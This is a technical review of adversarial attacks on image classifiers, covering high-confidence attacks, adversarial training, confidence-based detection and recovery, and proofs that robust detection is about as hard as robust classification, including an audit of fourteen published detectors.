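# Detecting and recovering from high-confidence adversarial attacks on robust classifiers

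## How classifiers are attacked, and what detection and recovery mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker shifts each pixel of a photograph by an amount that few people would notice, and a network that labelled the original "truck" labels the altered copy "frog". Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in neural networks in 2013. The defence that has held up best since then is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked inputs. The result, called a robust classifier, labels attacked inputs correctly much more often than an ordinary network does, but it still makes errors.

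Developers therefore often add a further layer that tries either to detect attacked inputs and refuse to classify them, or to recover the correct label, for example by altering the input before classifying it. Both approaches rely on a measurable difference between attacked inputs and ordinary ones. The simplest candidate is the network's confidence in its answer, which may be lower when someone has tampered with the picture. But an attacker who knows which difference the defence relies on can search for misclassified inputs that lack it.

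### Logits, confidence and distance

A network that sorts inputs into K classes computes one number per class, called a logit. Write Zᵢ(x) for the logit of class i on input x. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives 73% confidence, 3 gives 95%, and 5 gives 99.3%.

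Researchers also need to measure how much an attacker has changed an image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. All these norms are imperfect proxies for human perception.

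### A worked example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes to an input do so much damage because their effects add up. In a linear classifier with two classes and a single logit, z = w·x + b, which is positive when the answer is correct, a change δ to the input moves the logit by w·δ. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the attacker's best option is to move every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The logit then falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Because the model is linear, this is exactly the worst case, and the attacker can find it without a search.

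Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and every weight has absolute value 0.01, so ‖w‖₁ = 100. Suppose also that the clean input has a logit of +2 and the defender rejects every answer with confidence under 90%.

| Radius ε | Worst logit | Answer | Confidence | At a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | +2 | correct | 88% | rejected |
| 0.02 | 0 | tie | 50% | rejected |
| 0.03 | −1 | wrong | 73% | rejected |
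| 0.05 | −3 | wrong | 95% | accepted |

At a radius of 0.03, the attack changes the predicted class, but the 90% confidence threshold rejects the prediction. At 0.05, the wrong prediction passes. The classifier is more confident in it than in its correct prediction on the clean input, which the threshold rejects. To reach confidence p in the wrong class, the attacker needs a radius of (z + ln(p/(1 − p)))/‖w‖₁, which is 0.042 for a 90% threshold. If the defender lowers the threshold to 85% so that the clean input passes, a radius of 0.037 is enough.

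The attack depends on the direction of each pixel's change, so random noise of the same size would do almost nothing here. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the logit would typically move by about 0.03 instead of 3. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised its error from 1.6% to 99% with a radius of 0.25. That is a large radius, but the images are nearly black and white and people could still read them.

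### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is not linear, so the attacker has to search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss function, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and tries to make that loss as large as possible:

1. Start from the clean input, or from a random point within the radius around it.
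2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, its sign tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, and perhaps start again from other random points.

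One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead pushes the input towards a particular wrong class by lowering the loss computed for that class.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points but reached similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The search could still have missed a rare input with a much higher loss, and the result may not carry over to other networks or losses, or to a network with a detector attached.

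### Adversarial training

The same paper set out adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates in practice. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked version of each image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

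An ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. An adversarially trained network of the same design classified 87.3% correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Later networks have done better, but robust training still lowers clean accuracy somewhat and leaves many inputs open to attack.

Whether a detector can catch those remaining errors depends partly on how confident the classifier is in them. In a discouraging early result, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks and cut its error under such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the attacked inputs it still misclassified was 81.4%.

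### Low-confidence and high-confidence attacks

Many attacks look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, so they stop just past the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that any further slight change to such an input may restore the original answer. These inputs are also easy to detect with a confidence threshold.

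A high-confidence attack keeps going. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave the usual formula. For a target class t, the attacker minimises ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is positive until the target takes the lead and negative afterwards. The floor at −κ keeps the search from widening that lead indefinitely by making larger changes to the image. Once the target leads by κ, only the distance term affects the search, which then shrinks the change. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by trying different ones.

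With κ = 0, the attack only has to give the target class a minimal lead over the others. With a larger κ, the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least κ. The classifier's confidence in the target is then at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and κ = 5, this is 94%. But the scale of the logits differs greatly between networks, so the same κ can be much harder to reach on one network than on another. Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of the logits averaged 482 in a network trained with defensive distillation, an early defence that they broke, and 5.8 in the same network trained without it.

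An attacker with a fixed radius can also drop the distance term and maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class. Ordinary PGD instead minimises the probability of the correct class, so it might leave two wrong classes with 49% each, which a confidence threshold would reject. An attacker who wants high confidence would accept a slightly higher probability for the correct class to get one wrong class to 90%. Attackers can also add terms that target a particular detector.

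### Detection, rejection and recovery

A detector can be either the classifier with an extra "reject" output or a separate test of the input or the network's internal values. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, studied the most basic detector, which rejects an input if the classifier's confidence is below a chosen threshold and otherwise lets the classifier answer as usual.

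They also proposed a way to recover the correct label. The defender searches a small neighbourhood of the input for the point where the network is most confident, and returns the label found there. This search is itself an adversarial attack. It works if the network's most confident prediction nearby is the correct class, and Wu and colleagues argued that adversarial training makes this more likely. The method fails in the linear example. After the attack at radius 0.03 the logit is −1, and a search of the same radius can reach anything from −4 to +2. The most confident point is at −4, so the defender returns the wrong label with more confidence than before the search.

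### How to count the errors

A false positive is a clean input that the detector rejects. A false negative is an attacked input that the detector accepts with a wrong label. Some papers count clean inputs as positives, so their "99% true positive rate" is a false-positive rate of 1% in the terms used here.

Moving a detector's threshold to miss fewer attacks raises its false-positive rate, and vice versa. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, thought a defender would probably need a false-positive rate well below 1%. At 1%, a service receiving a million ordinary images a day would reject 10,000 of them.

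Many papers summarize the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging clean inputs with one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked input a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss every attack at a low false positive rate. Suppose 1% of clean inputs score higher than every attacked input, and the other 99% score lower. The AUC is 0.99, but a defender who can tolerate only 0.5% false positives catches no attacks.

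A worse problem is that a detector's AUC depends on which attacks are in the test. For example, a detector might treat low confidence as the sign of an attack. If all the inputs resemble the one in the worked example, clean inputs have a confidence of 88%. Attacks that stop at the boundary have about 50%, so the AUC is 1. If the attacks instead use a radius of 0.05, their confidence is 95%, and the same detector has an AUC of 0.

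In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) re-tested a published detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the logits shift. At one noise level, with 5% false positives, it caught 99.9% of standard attacks but only 2.2% of attacks built to produce logits resembling those of clean images.

Robust accuracy with detection avoids this. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines its complement, the robust risk. A defence succeeds on an input only if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every allowed change, either rejects the changed version or labels it correctly. A detector that rejects everything therefore scores zero. In the linear example with an 85% threshold, the defence succeeds on the input at a radius of 0.03 and fails at 0.05.

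Tramèr notes that an AUC alone gives no useful bound on robust risk with detection. The false-positive and false-negative rates at a fixed threshold do give one, because this risk is at most their sum plus the error on clean inputs. If the false-positive rate is 20%, the false-negative rate is 19% and the clean error is 5%, robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The bound requires the false-negative rate under the worst possible attack, which experimenters can only approximate with the attacks they have.

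How far off they may be is clear from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They trained a network on images of house numbers to give low confidence on attacked inputs, and set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that it classified correctly. Then they ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. The best single run produced a robust error of 23.6%. When they kept the most damaging result for each image across all runs, the error was 39.1%. (They count errors among inputs that can pass the threshold, so the figures are not exactly Tramèr's robust risk.)

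### What the attacker knows

The least informed attacker does not know that there is a detector. Carlini and Wagner call this attacker oblivious. A defence that fails against an oblivious attacker will also fail against a better-informed one. The best-informed attacker, called white-box, has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and can compute gradients through the two together.

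Most real attackers are somewhere in between. They may only be able to send inputs and read the answers. If the answers include full probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an input. With only a label, the attacker learns just which side of a boundary the input is on. Attackers who can see when an input is rejected also learn where the detector's boundary lies.

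Hosseini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule from cryptography, and assume that even an attacker without the target's parameters knows how the defence works. Such an attacker can train a similar model, use full knowledge of that model to create adversarial inputs, and send them to the target.

High-confidence adversarial examples are also more likely to transfer from one model to another. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the data, and used attacks made on one to fool the other. The success rate rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. Robust classifiers resist transferred attacks better, though much depends on the model used to make the attacks. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, attacks made on an ordinarily trained copy left accuracy at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean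 images. Attacks made on a second adversarially trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when the same 7-step attack was run on the network itself.

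## Proofs about the confidence of adversarially trained models

Wu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect an adversarially trained network to make its remaining errors with low confidence. They assumed, as is common in machine learning, that natural images of different classes lie on or near separate surfaces in the space of all possible images. A good network would be confident near those surfaces and unsure elsewhere, so no small change to an image would turn a confident "truck" into a confident "frog". They proved that a network has this property if its loss under attack is low enough.

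### The separation property

Draw an input x with correct label y at random from the data. Call it bad if some point within distance δ of it receives a probability of p or more for a wrong label. A network has (p, q, δ)-separation if at most a fraction q of inputs are bad:

Pr[ some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ and some y′ ≠ y have F_y′(x′) ≥ p ] ≤ q

For example, (0.9, 0.05, 8/255)-separation means that for at least 95% of images, no attack within a radius of 8/255 can produce a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence. It still allows wrong answers with 89% confidence on every image.

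If the defender rejects every answer with confidence below p, then q limits the share of inputs on which an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted, but it does not limit false positives. For example, a network that is never confident has perfect separation but is useless, because the defender rejects all its answers.

### The proof

Let ρ be the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the radius. This is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise. For the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln F_y, the argument is:

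1. If an input is bad, a wrong label has probability p or more at some point x′ within the radius. Probabilities sum to one, so the correct label has at most 1 − p there.
2. The loss at x′ is therefore at least −ln(1 − p), and so is the worst-case loss for that input.
3. Markov's inequality holds that a non-negative quantity with average ρ can be a or more in at most a fraction ρ/a of cases. Setting a = −ln(1 − p) gives q ≤ ρ / (−ln(1 − p)).

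The same steps work for any loss that falls as the correct label's probability rises, but the bound can be weaker. With the squared loss (1 − F_y)², the bound is ρ/p², which never drops below ρ however high the defender sets the threshold p. This is because the squared loss is at most 1 even for a completely confident error, whereas cross-entropy is unbounded.

The table gives the cross-entropy bound on q for three values of ρ.

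| Confidence p | −ln(1 − p) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1.25 | ρ = 3.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 72% | no limit | no limit |
| 90% | 2.30 | 22% | 54% | no limit |
| 99% | 4.61 | 11% | 27% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 7% | 18% | 57% |

The bound falls slowly even in the first column, because each extra nine in the threshold adds only 2.3 to the denominator. With ρ = 0.5, the defender would need a threshold of about 99.995% to get q down to 5%.

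The other two columns are closer to real networks. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) ran PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts on eight published robust networks for CIFAR-10. The average loss on attacked test images ranged from 1.02 to 1.98, and one ordinary adversarially trained network had 1.25. They also trained their own network for 150 passes through the data. Its loss under attack was 0.17 on training images, which would limit q to 7% at p = 0.9. On test images its loss was 3.91, higher than the 2.30 of a network that gave each of the ten classes 10%.

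Much of the final loss came from the model's confidence in wrong predictions. At the best point in training, the loss under attack was 1.53 and the error was 52.3%. By the end, the loss had risen to 3.91, but the error had risen only to 61.0%. Long adversarial training can therefore produce the confident errors that a threshold fails to catch.

A high loss does not prove that a network makes confident errors. A network that gives every class a probability of 10% is never confident, yet its bound at p = 0.9 is exactly 100%. Among the eight published networks, the one with the highest loss under attack (1.98) had the lowest error under the same attack (36.6%). Its loss on clean images was 1.84, so it probably had low confidence on nearly every image.

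### Why low-confidence errors remain

With ρ = 0.5, a hundred inputs have a total worst-case loss of 50. An error at 99% confidence adds at least 4.61 to this total, so there can be at most ten. A near-tie adds 0.69, so there can be at most 72. Wu and colleagues proved that the limit for near-ties is tight, since a network could have a worst-case loss of 0.69 on 72% of inputs and zero on the rest. An attacker could change most of this network's answers, but a confidence threshold just above 50% would reject all the wrong ones.

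This is their argument for rejecting low-confidence inputs. Developers train on a finite set of images and never bring the loss to zero, so many low-confidence errors may remain even in a fairly good network. In the experiments, a confidence threshold removed most errors at small perturbation radii but far fewer near the training radius.

Later theoretical work found the same weakness near the decision boundary. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) bounds how far a two-class classifier's error under attack can exceed the lowest possible error, given how far its worst-case loss exceeds the minimum. If some classifier could make no errors under attack, the bound takes the same form as that of Wu and colleagues at p = 1/2. In general, however, no convex loss, including cross-entropy, guarantees that minimising the loss also minimises error under attack.

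The known counterexample has two classes spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. Suppose a classifier gives class A a probability slightly above 50% everywhere except at the exact centre, where it gives slightly less. Its loss is almost as low as possible, but under attack it is wrong on every input, because the attacker moves each A to the centre and leaves each B where it is. A classifier that always answered A would be wrong only half the time. Frank regards such data as atypical. The errors in this example all have confidence barely above 50%, so a confidence threshold would reject them, along with every clean input.

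*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) objects more broadly that training on a substitute loss instead of the error itself voids any guarantee about the finished network's robustness. The figures above are consistent with this in practice. At p = 1/2, the bound exceeds 100% when ρ is above 0.69, as it was for all eight published networks.

A low ρ also doesn't guarantee that clean inputs pass the threshold. At p = 0.9, a clean input passes with the right answer only if its loss is at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105. With ρ = 0.5, Markov's inequality would allow every clean input to exceed that, so the defender has to measure false positives separately. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, also objected that most studies don't penalize rejecting a perturbed input, even if the change was tiny and the classifier could have answered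 correctly. In their theory, the penalty for rejection is highest for the smallest changes.

### Confidence in the correct label

The proof relies on the probability of the correct label, which the loss measures, but a detector can use only the probability of the top label. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this difference on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 53.6% of images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack. With a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly classified images, accuracy on the accepted images was 57.2%. With a threshold on the correct label's probability, it was 88.8%.

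A detector can't use the second threshold in practice, because doing so requires knowing the correct label. Pang and colleagues therefore trained an extra output, A(x), to predict the ratio of the correct label's probability to the top label's. This ratio is 1 when the network's prediction is correct and lower when it is wrong. Multiplying the network's confidence by A(x) gives an estimate of the correct label's probability, which they call rectified confidence.

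They proved that if A(x) is off by at most ξ/2, and the detector first rejects every input with confidence of 1/(2 − ξ) or less, then rectified confidence is above 1/2 for every remaining correct answer and below 1/2 for every remaining wrong one. For example, if A(x) can be off by 0.25, then ξ is 0.5 and the confidence threshold is 2/3, so a correct answer that passes it has a rectified confidence above 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5.

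The guarantee depends on A(x) being that accurate at the attacked input. An attacker who knows the defence will look for inputs where the classifier and A(x) are both wrong, and the theorem does not rule out such inputs. Pang and colleagues argued that learning A(x) to this accuracy may be easier than learning a robust classifier.

### Attacks only give a lower limit on the loss

The bound of Wu and colleagues requires the true worst-case loss. An attack may miss the worst point, so a measured value of ρ can be too low but never too high, whereas the proof requires a value guaranteed not to be too low.

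The choice of attack can change the calculated limit a lot. For the published network with a loss of 1.25 under PGD, Stutz and colleagues also recorded a loss of 0.59 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that stops once the label changes. At p = 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 26% with the AutoAttack loss and 54% with the PGD loss, but neither limit is proven.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that text classifiers with extremely high or low confidence appeared more robust because their confidence made the attacks' search for adversarial examples noisier, but the classifiers were still open to attack.

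Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure separation directly. They searched within a radius of about 8/255 around each of 300 test images for wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. They found such answers for 26 images with the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, and for 277 with an ordinarily trained one. Using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, they concluded with 90% probability that q was at most 18.7% for the robust network and at least 82.3% for the other.

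The conclusion about the ordinary network is sound, because each attack found proves that the image is bad. The conclusion about the robust network doesn't follow, because Chebyshev's inequality accounts for an unlucky sample of images but not for attacks that the search missed. In the same paper, a PGD search that targeted each wrong class in turn found 90%-confident errors for 29.7% of the images that the network had classified correctly. At a clean accuracy of 87.3%, that is about 26% of all images, well over the supposed maximum.

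Proving an upper limit on confidence requires a different method. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. This gives each input an ℓ2 radius within which the predicted label provably cannot change and the confidence provably stays within a certain range. If the predicted label is already wrong, the top of that range limits how confident an attacker can make the prediction. These guarantees cover the smoothed network, not the original.

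*CalCErt* (2026) limits how much the confidence of an existing medical image classifier can change within an ℓ2 radius of each input, without smoothing or retraining. It calculates this limit from an estimate of how fast the confidence can change near the input, so the limit fails wherever that estimate is too low.

### Robust networks are often underconfident

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that adversarial training makes a network's confidence lower than its accuracy.

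The proof assumes two classes and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability that an input belongs to class A. Ordinary training leads the network to predict z. If an attacker can shift the prediction by β in either direction, adversarial training minimises −z·ln(α − β) − (1 − z)·ln(1 − α − β) over the prediction α. The solution is α = z − β(2z − 1), which is closer to 1/2 than z is. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the adversarially trained network predicts 82% instead of 90%.

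An attacker can still make the model highly confident in the wrong class, even when its confidence on clean inputs is lower. In the same example, if the input belongs to class B, the attacker can raise the prediction for A from 82% to 92%. The proof also treats β as fixed, although in a real network it changes during training.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that robust networks are less overconfident than ordinary ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced this on similar networks, with an average calibration error of 0.09 for robust networks and 0.27 for ordinary ones, but found that adversarial training worsens calibration across a broader set of networks. These findings can both be true because underconfidence also counts as miscalibration.

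The CIFAR-10 results of Emde and colleagues fit this explanation. Their adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 20.7% on clean images, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary one. An attack that made the robust network more confident in its existing answers reduced its calibration error to 11.9%. Even good calibration on clean images would not limit q, because calibration is an average over a given set of inputs.

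### The training radius and recovery

The guarantee of Wu and colleagues covers only the radius at which ρ is low. In their earlier work on confidence calibration, Stutz and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network they had trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. With a threshold that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, its error under attack was 1.7% at a radius of 0.3 and 100% at 0.4. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the error rose from 45.1% at 0.03 to 84.5% at 0.06. Adversarial training teaches the network to stay confident up to the edge of the training radius but does not control its confidence at larger radii.

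Developers can't simply train at a much larger radius, because the neighbourhoods of different classes start to overlap. Stutz and colleagues proved that this can cause errors, using two points with different labels, exactly one radius apart, that make up 70% and 30% of the data. The best classifier under adversarial training gets the rarer point wrong. If training instead lowers the target confidence with distance, until all classes are equally likely at the edge, the best classifier gets both right.

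The limited radius matters even more for recovery, in which the defender searches near the input for the network's most confident answer. If the attacker moves the input by up to η and the defender then searches within ξ, the search can end up η + ξ from the clean input. The network therefore needs separation at a radius of

δ ≥ η + ξ

Separation only rules out confident wrong answers, which is not enough for recovery to work. Wu and colleagues also required a point within the search radius where the network gives the correct label a probability of at least p. If such a point exists for every possible attacked version of an input, a perfect search returns the correct label.

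The simplest way to meet this second condition is to search at least as far as the attacker can move, so ξ ≥ η. The search region then includes the clean input, which the network only needs to classify correctly with confidence p. But δ must then be at least 2η, so a network with separation up to 8/255 can guarantee recovery only from attacks of up to 4/255. Wu and colleagues used equal radii of 0.010 and 0.015 in their recovery experiments and recovered some of the correct labels. Even when the conditions hold, the defender's search can miss the most confident point.

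## Proofs that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

Recovery by searching for the most confident answer halves the radius that a defender can protect. Tramèr proved that the same halving applies to every detector, however it detects attacks. Any detector that withstands all attacks within ε yields a classifier that withstands all attacks within ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. The reverse also holds, with some loss of clean accuracy. A claim that a new detector is robust therefore implies a claim about classifiers, whose robustness researchers have tested much more thoroughly.

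Both theorems use robust accuracy with detection, which counts rejecting an attacked input as a success and rejecting a clean input as a failure. The share of inputs on which the detector fails is denoted β.

### Building a classifier from a detector

The classifier receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from the clean input x.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
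2. If it rejects, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label it gives there.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

To see why this works, take an input x with correct label y on which the detector succeeds. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may land on some other point x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far that point can be from the clean input:

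d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts no input within ε of x that it mislabels, so the label at x′ is also y. The classifier is therefore correct under every attack within ε/2 on every input where the detector succeeds, so its robust error is at most β. Its clean error is also no higher than the detector's, because it returns the detector's answer whenever the detector gives one.

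In a small example, each input is a single number, with clean inputs of class A at 0 and clean inputs of class B at 10. A detector answers A for inputs from −1 to 1, answers B for inputs from 9 to 11, and rejects all others. An attacker has to move a clean input by at least 9 to get a wrong answer accepted, so the detector withstands attacks of up to 8. The classifier built from it searches within 4 of its input. The table shows what happens when the attacker moves the clean input at 0.

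| Attacked input | Detector | Accepted points within 4 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no search needed | A |
| 4 | rejects | 0 to 1 (A) | A |
| 5 | rejects | 1 (A) and 9 (B) | A or B |
| 8 | rejects | 9 to 11 (B) | B, wrong |

The detector remains robust to perturbations of size 8, but the classifier is reliable only up to size 4. For larger perturbations, the search can reach inputs that are accepted but assigned to the wrong class.

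Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver sees a mixture such as 011 and can detect the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearer codeword. This works after one flip but not after two, because two flips can turn 000 into 011, which is nearer to 111. The code therefore detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In the analogy, clean inputs are the codewords, the attack is the noise, and the search in step 2 is the decoding.

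### Building a detector from a classifier

The second construction starts from a classifier whose robust error at ε/2 is β, and produces a detector for attacks of up to ε.

1. Run the classifier on x̂ to get a label.
2. Search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one with a different label.
3. If there is one, reject x̂. Otherwise, return the label from step 1.

If the classifier is robust on a clean input x, it gives the correct label y to every point within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker then moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result x̂ with label ŷ, the classifier gives ŷ to every point within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so ŷ = y and the accepted label is correct.

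In the number example, a classifier that answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards withstands attacks of up to 4. The detector built from it rejects everything from 1 up to 9, so it rejects an input that an attacker has moved from 0 to 8.

Tramèr states this theorem for any metric, but the last step of the proof requires a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but not under the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, because no image lies halfway between two that differ in one pixel. With ε = 1, a search within a distance of 1/2 covers only the input itself, so the detector would accept every input, even where changing one pixel changes the label.

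The construction also lowers clean accuracy. If a clean input of class A lies at 2, the classifier labels it correctly, but the detector rejects it because the boundary is only 3 away. In general, the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the best CIFAR-10 entry as of April 2026 classified 93.7% of clean images correctly and 73.7% under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A detector built from it for attacks of up to 16/255 would reject correctly classified images that make up at least 20% of all clean images. This is more than 20 times the rate that Carlini and Wagner thought a defender could tolerate.

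Building a classifier from a detector has no such drawback, so the two tasks are not quite equivalent. For example, a detector with 94% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy at 16/255 would not imply a record-breaking classifier, but this method could not produce that detector from today's best classifier.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, made the detector fast by using PGD for the search. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 44.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. When they rejected every input whose label PGD could change within a further 2/255, robust accuracy with detection was 63.4% under an attack designed for the defence. That attack looks for a misclassified input far enough from the decision boundary that the defender's search fails to change its label.

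It is unclear how much of this gain is real. In a separate test of an adversarially trained network with rejection, the same kind of attack reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while AutoAttack, which ignores the rejection step, left it at 59.2%. PGD can also miss a nearby change of label, in which case the detector accepts an input that the exact construction would reject.

### Training data and running time

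The classifier in the first theorem changes only how the trained detector is applied to new inputs, so it needs no additional training data. It does need a lot of computation time, because it must search for an accepted point near each image. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is a non-convex search over 3,072 colour values and may be intractable. A gradient search is fast but can fail, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

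The main way to resist the theorem's conclusion is to accept the proof but object that the resulting classifier is too slow to be useful. Unlimited computation may make robust classification much easier. If so, the existence of such a classifier would be unsurprising and would not be a reason to doubt the detector.

Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, and that the limit seems to be a lack of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task with Gaussian data, more robust classifiers need more training data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images while doing far worse on new ones, so more computation during training would not obviously help. The classifier in the theorem can also use unlimited computation only to search after it receives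 an input, not to retrain the detector.

This reply depends on current methods, so a new one could overturn it. Theorists have proved that limits on computing power do matter for some artificial tasks. Tramèr considers those tasks unnatural and argues that an efficient process must exist for ordinary photographs, since human vision copes with small changes to them.

Because the construction requires no extra data, many known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have high robust error at some radius r. Any detector with the same clean accuracy then has at least that error at 2r. (Tramèr writes r/2, but 2r follows from the theorem.) Limits that assume a fast classifier don't carry over, because the classifier built from a detector may be slow.

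### The audit of fourteen published detectors

When Tramèr was writing, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra photographs had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. Researchers would have been very sceptical of a new classifier with 90% at 4/255, but less sceptical of a detector with 90% at 8/255, even though the theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent apart from running time.

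Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). He left out papers that reported only an AUC. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound that adds them up, which can understate the paper's claim because the same image may be counted as an error more than once. He then compared each detector with the best robust classifier at half the radius. The table gives six of the comparisons.

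| Dataset | Norm | Detector's radius | Detector's claim | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than any that existed. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but the margin was 7 percentage points or less for three.

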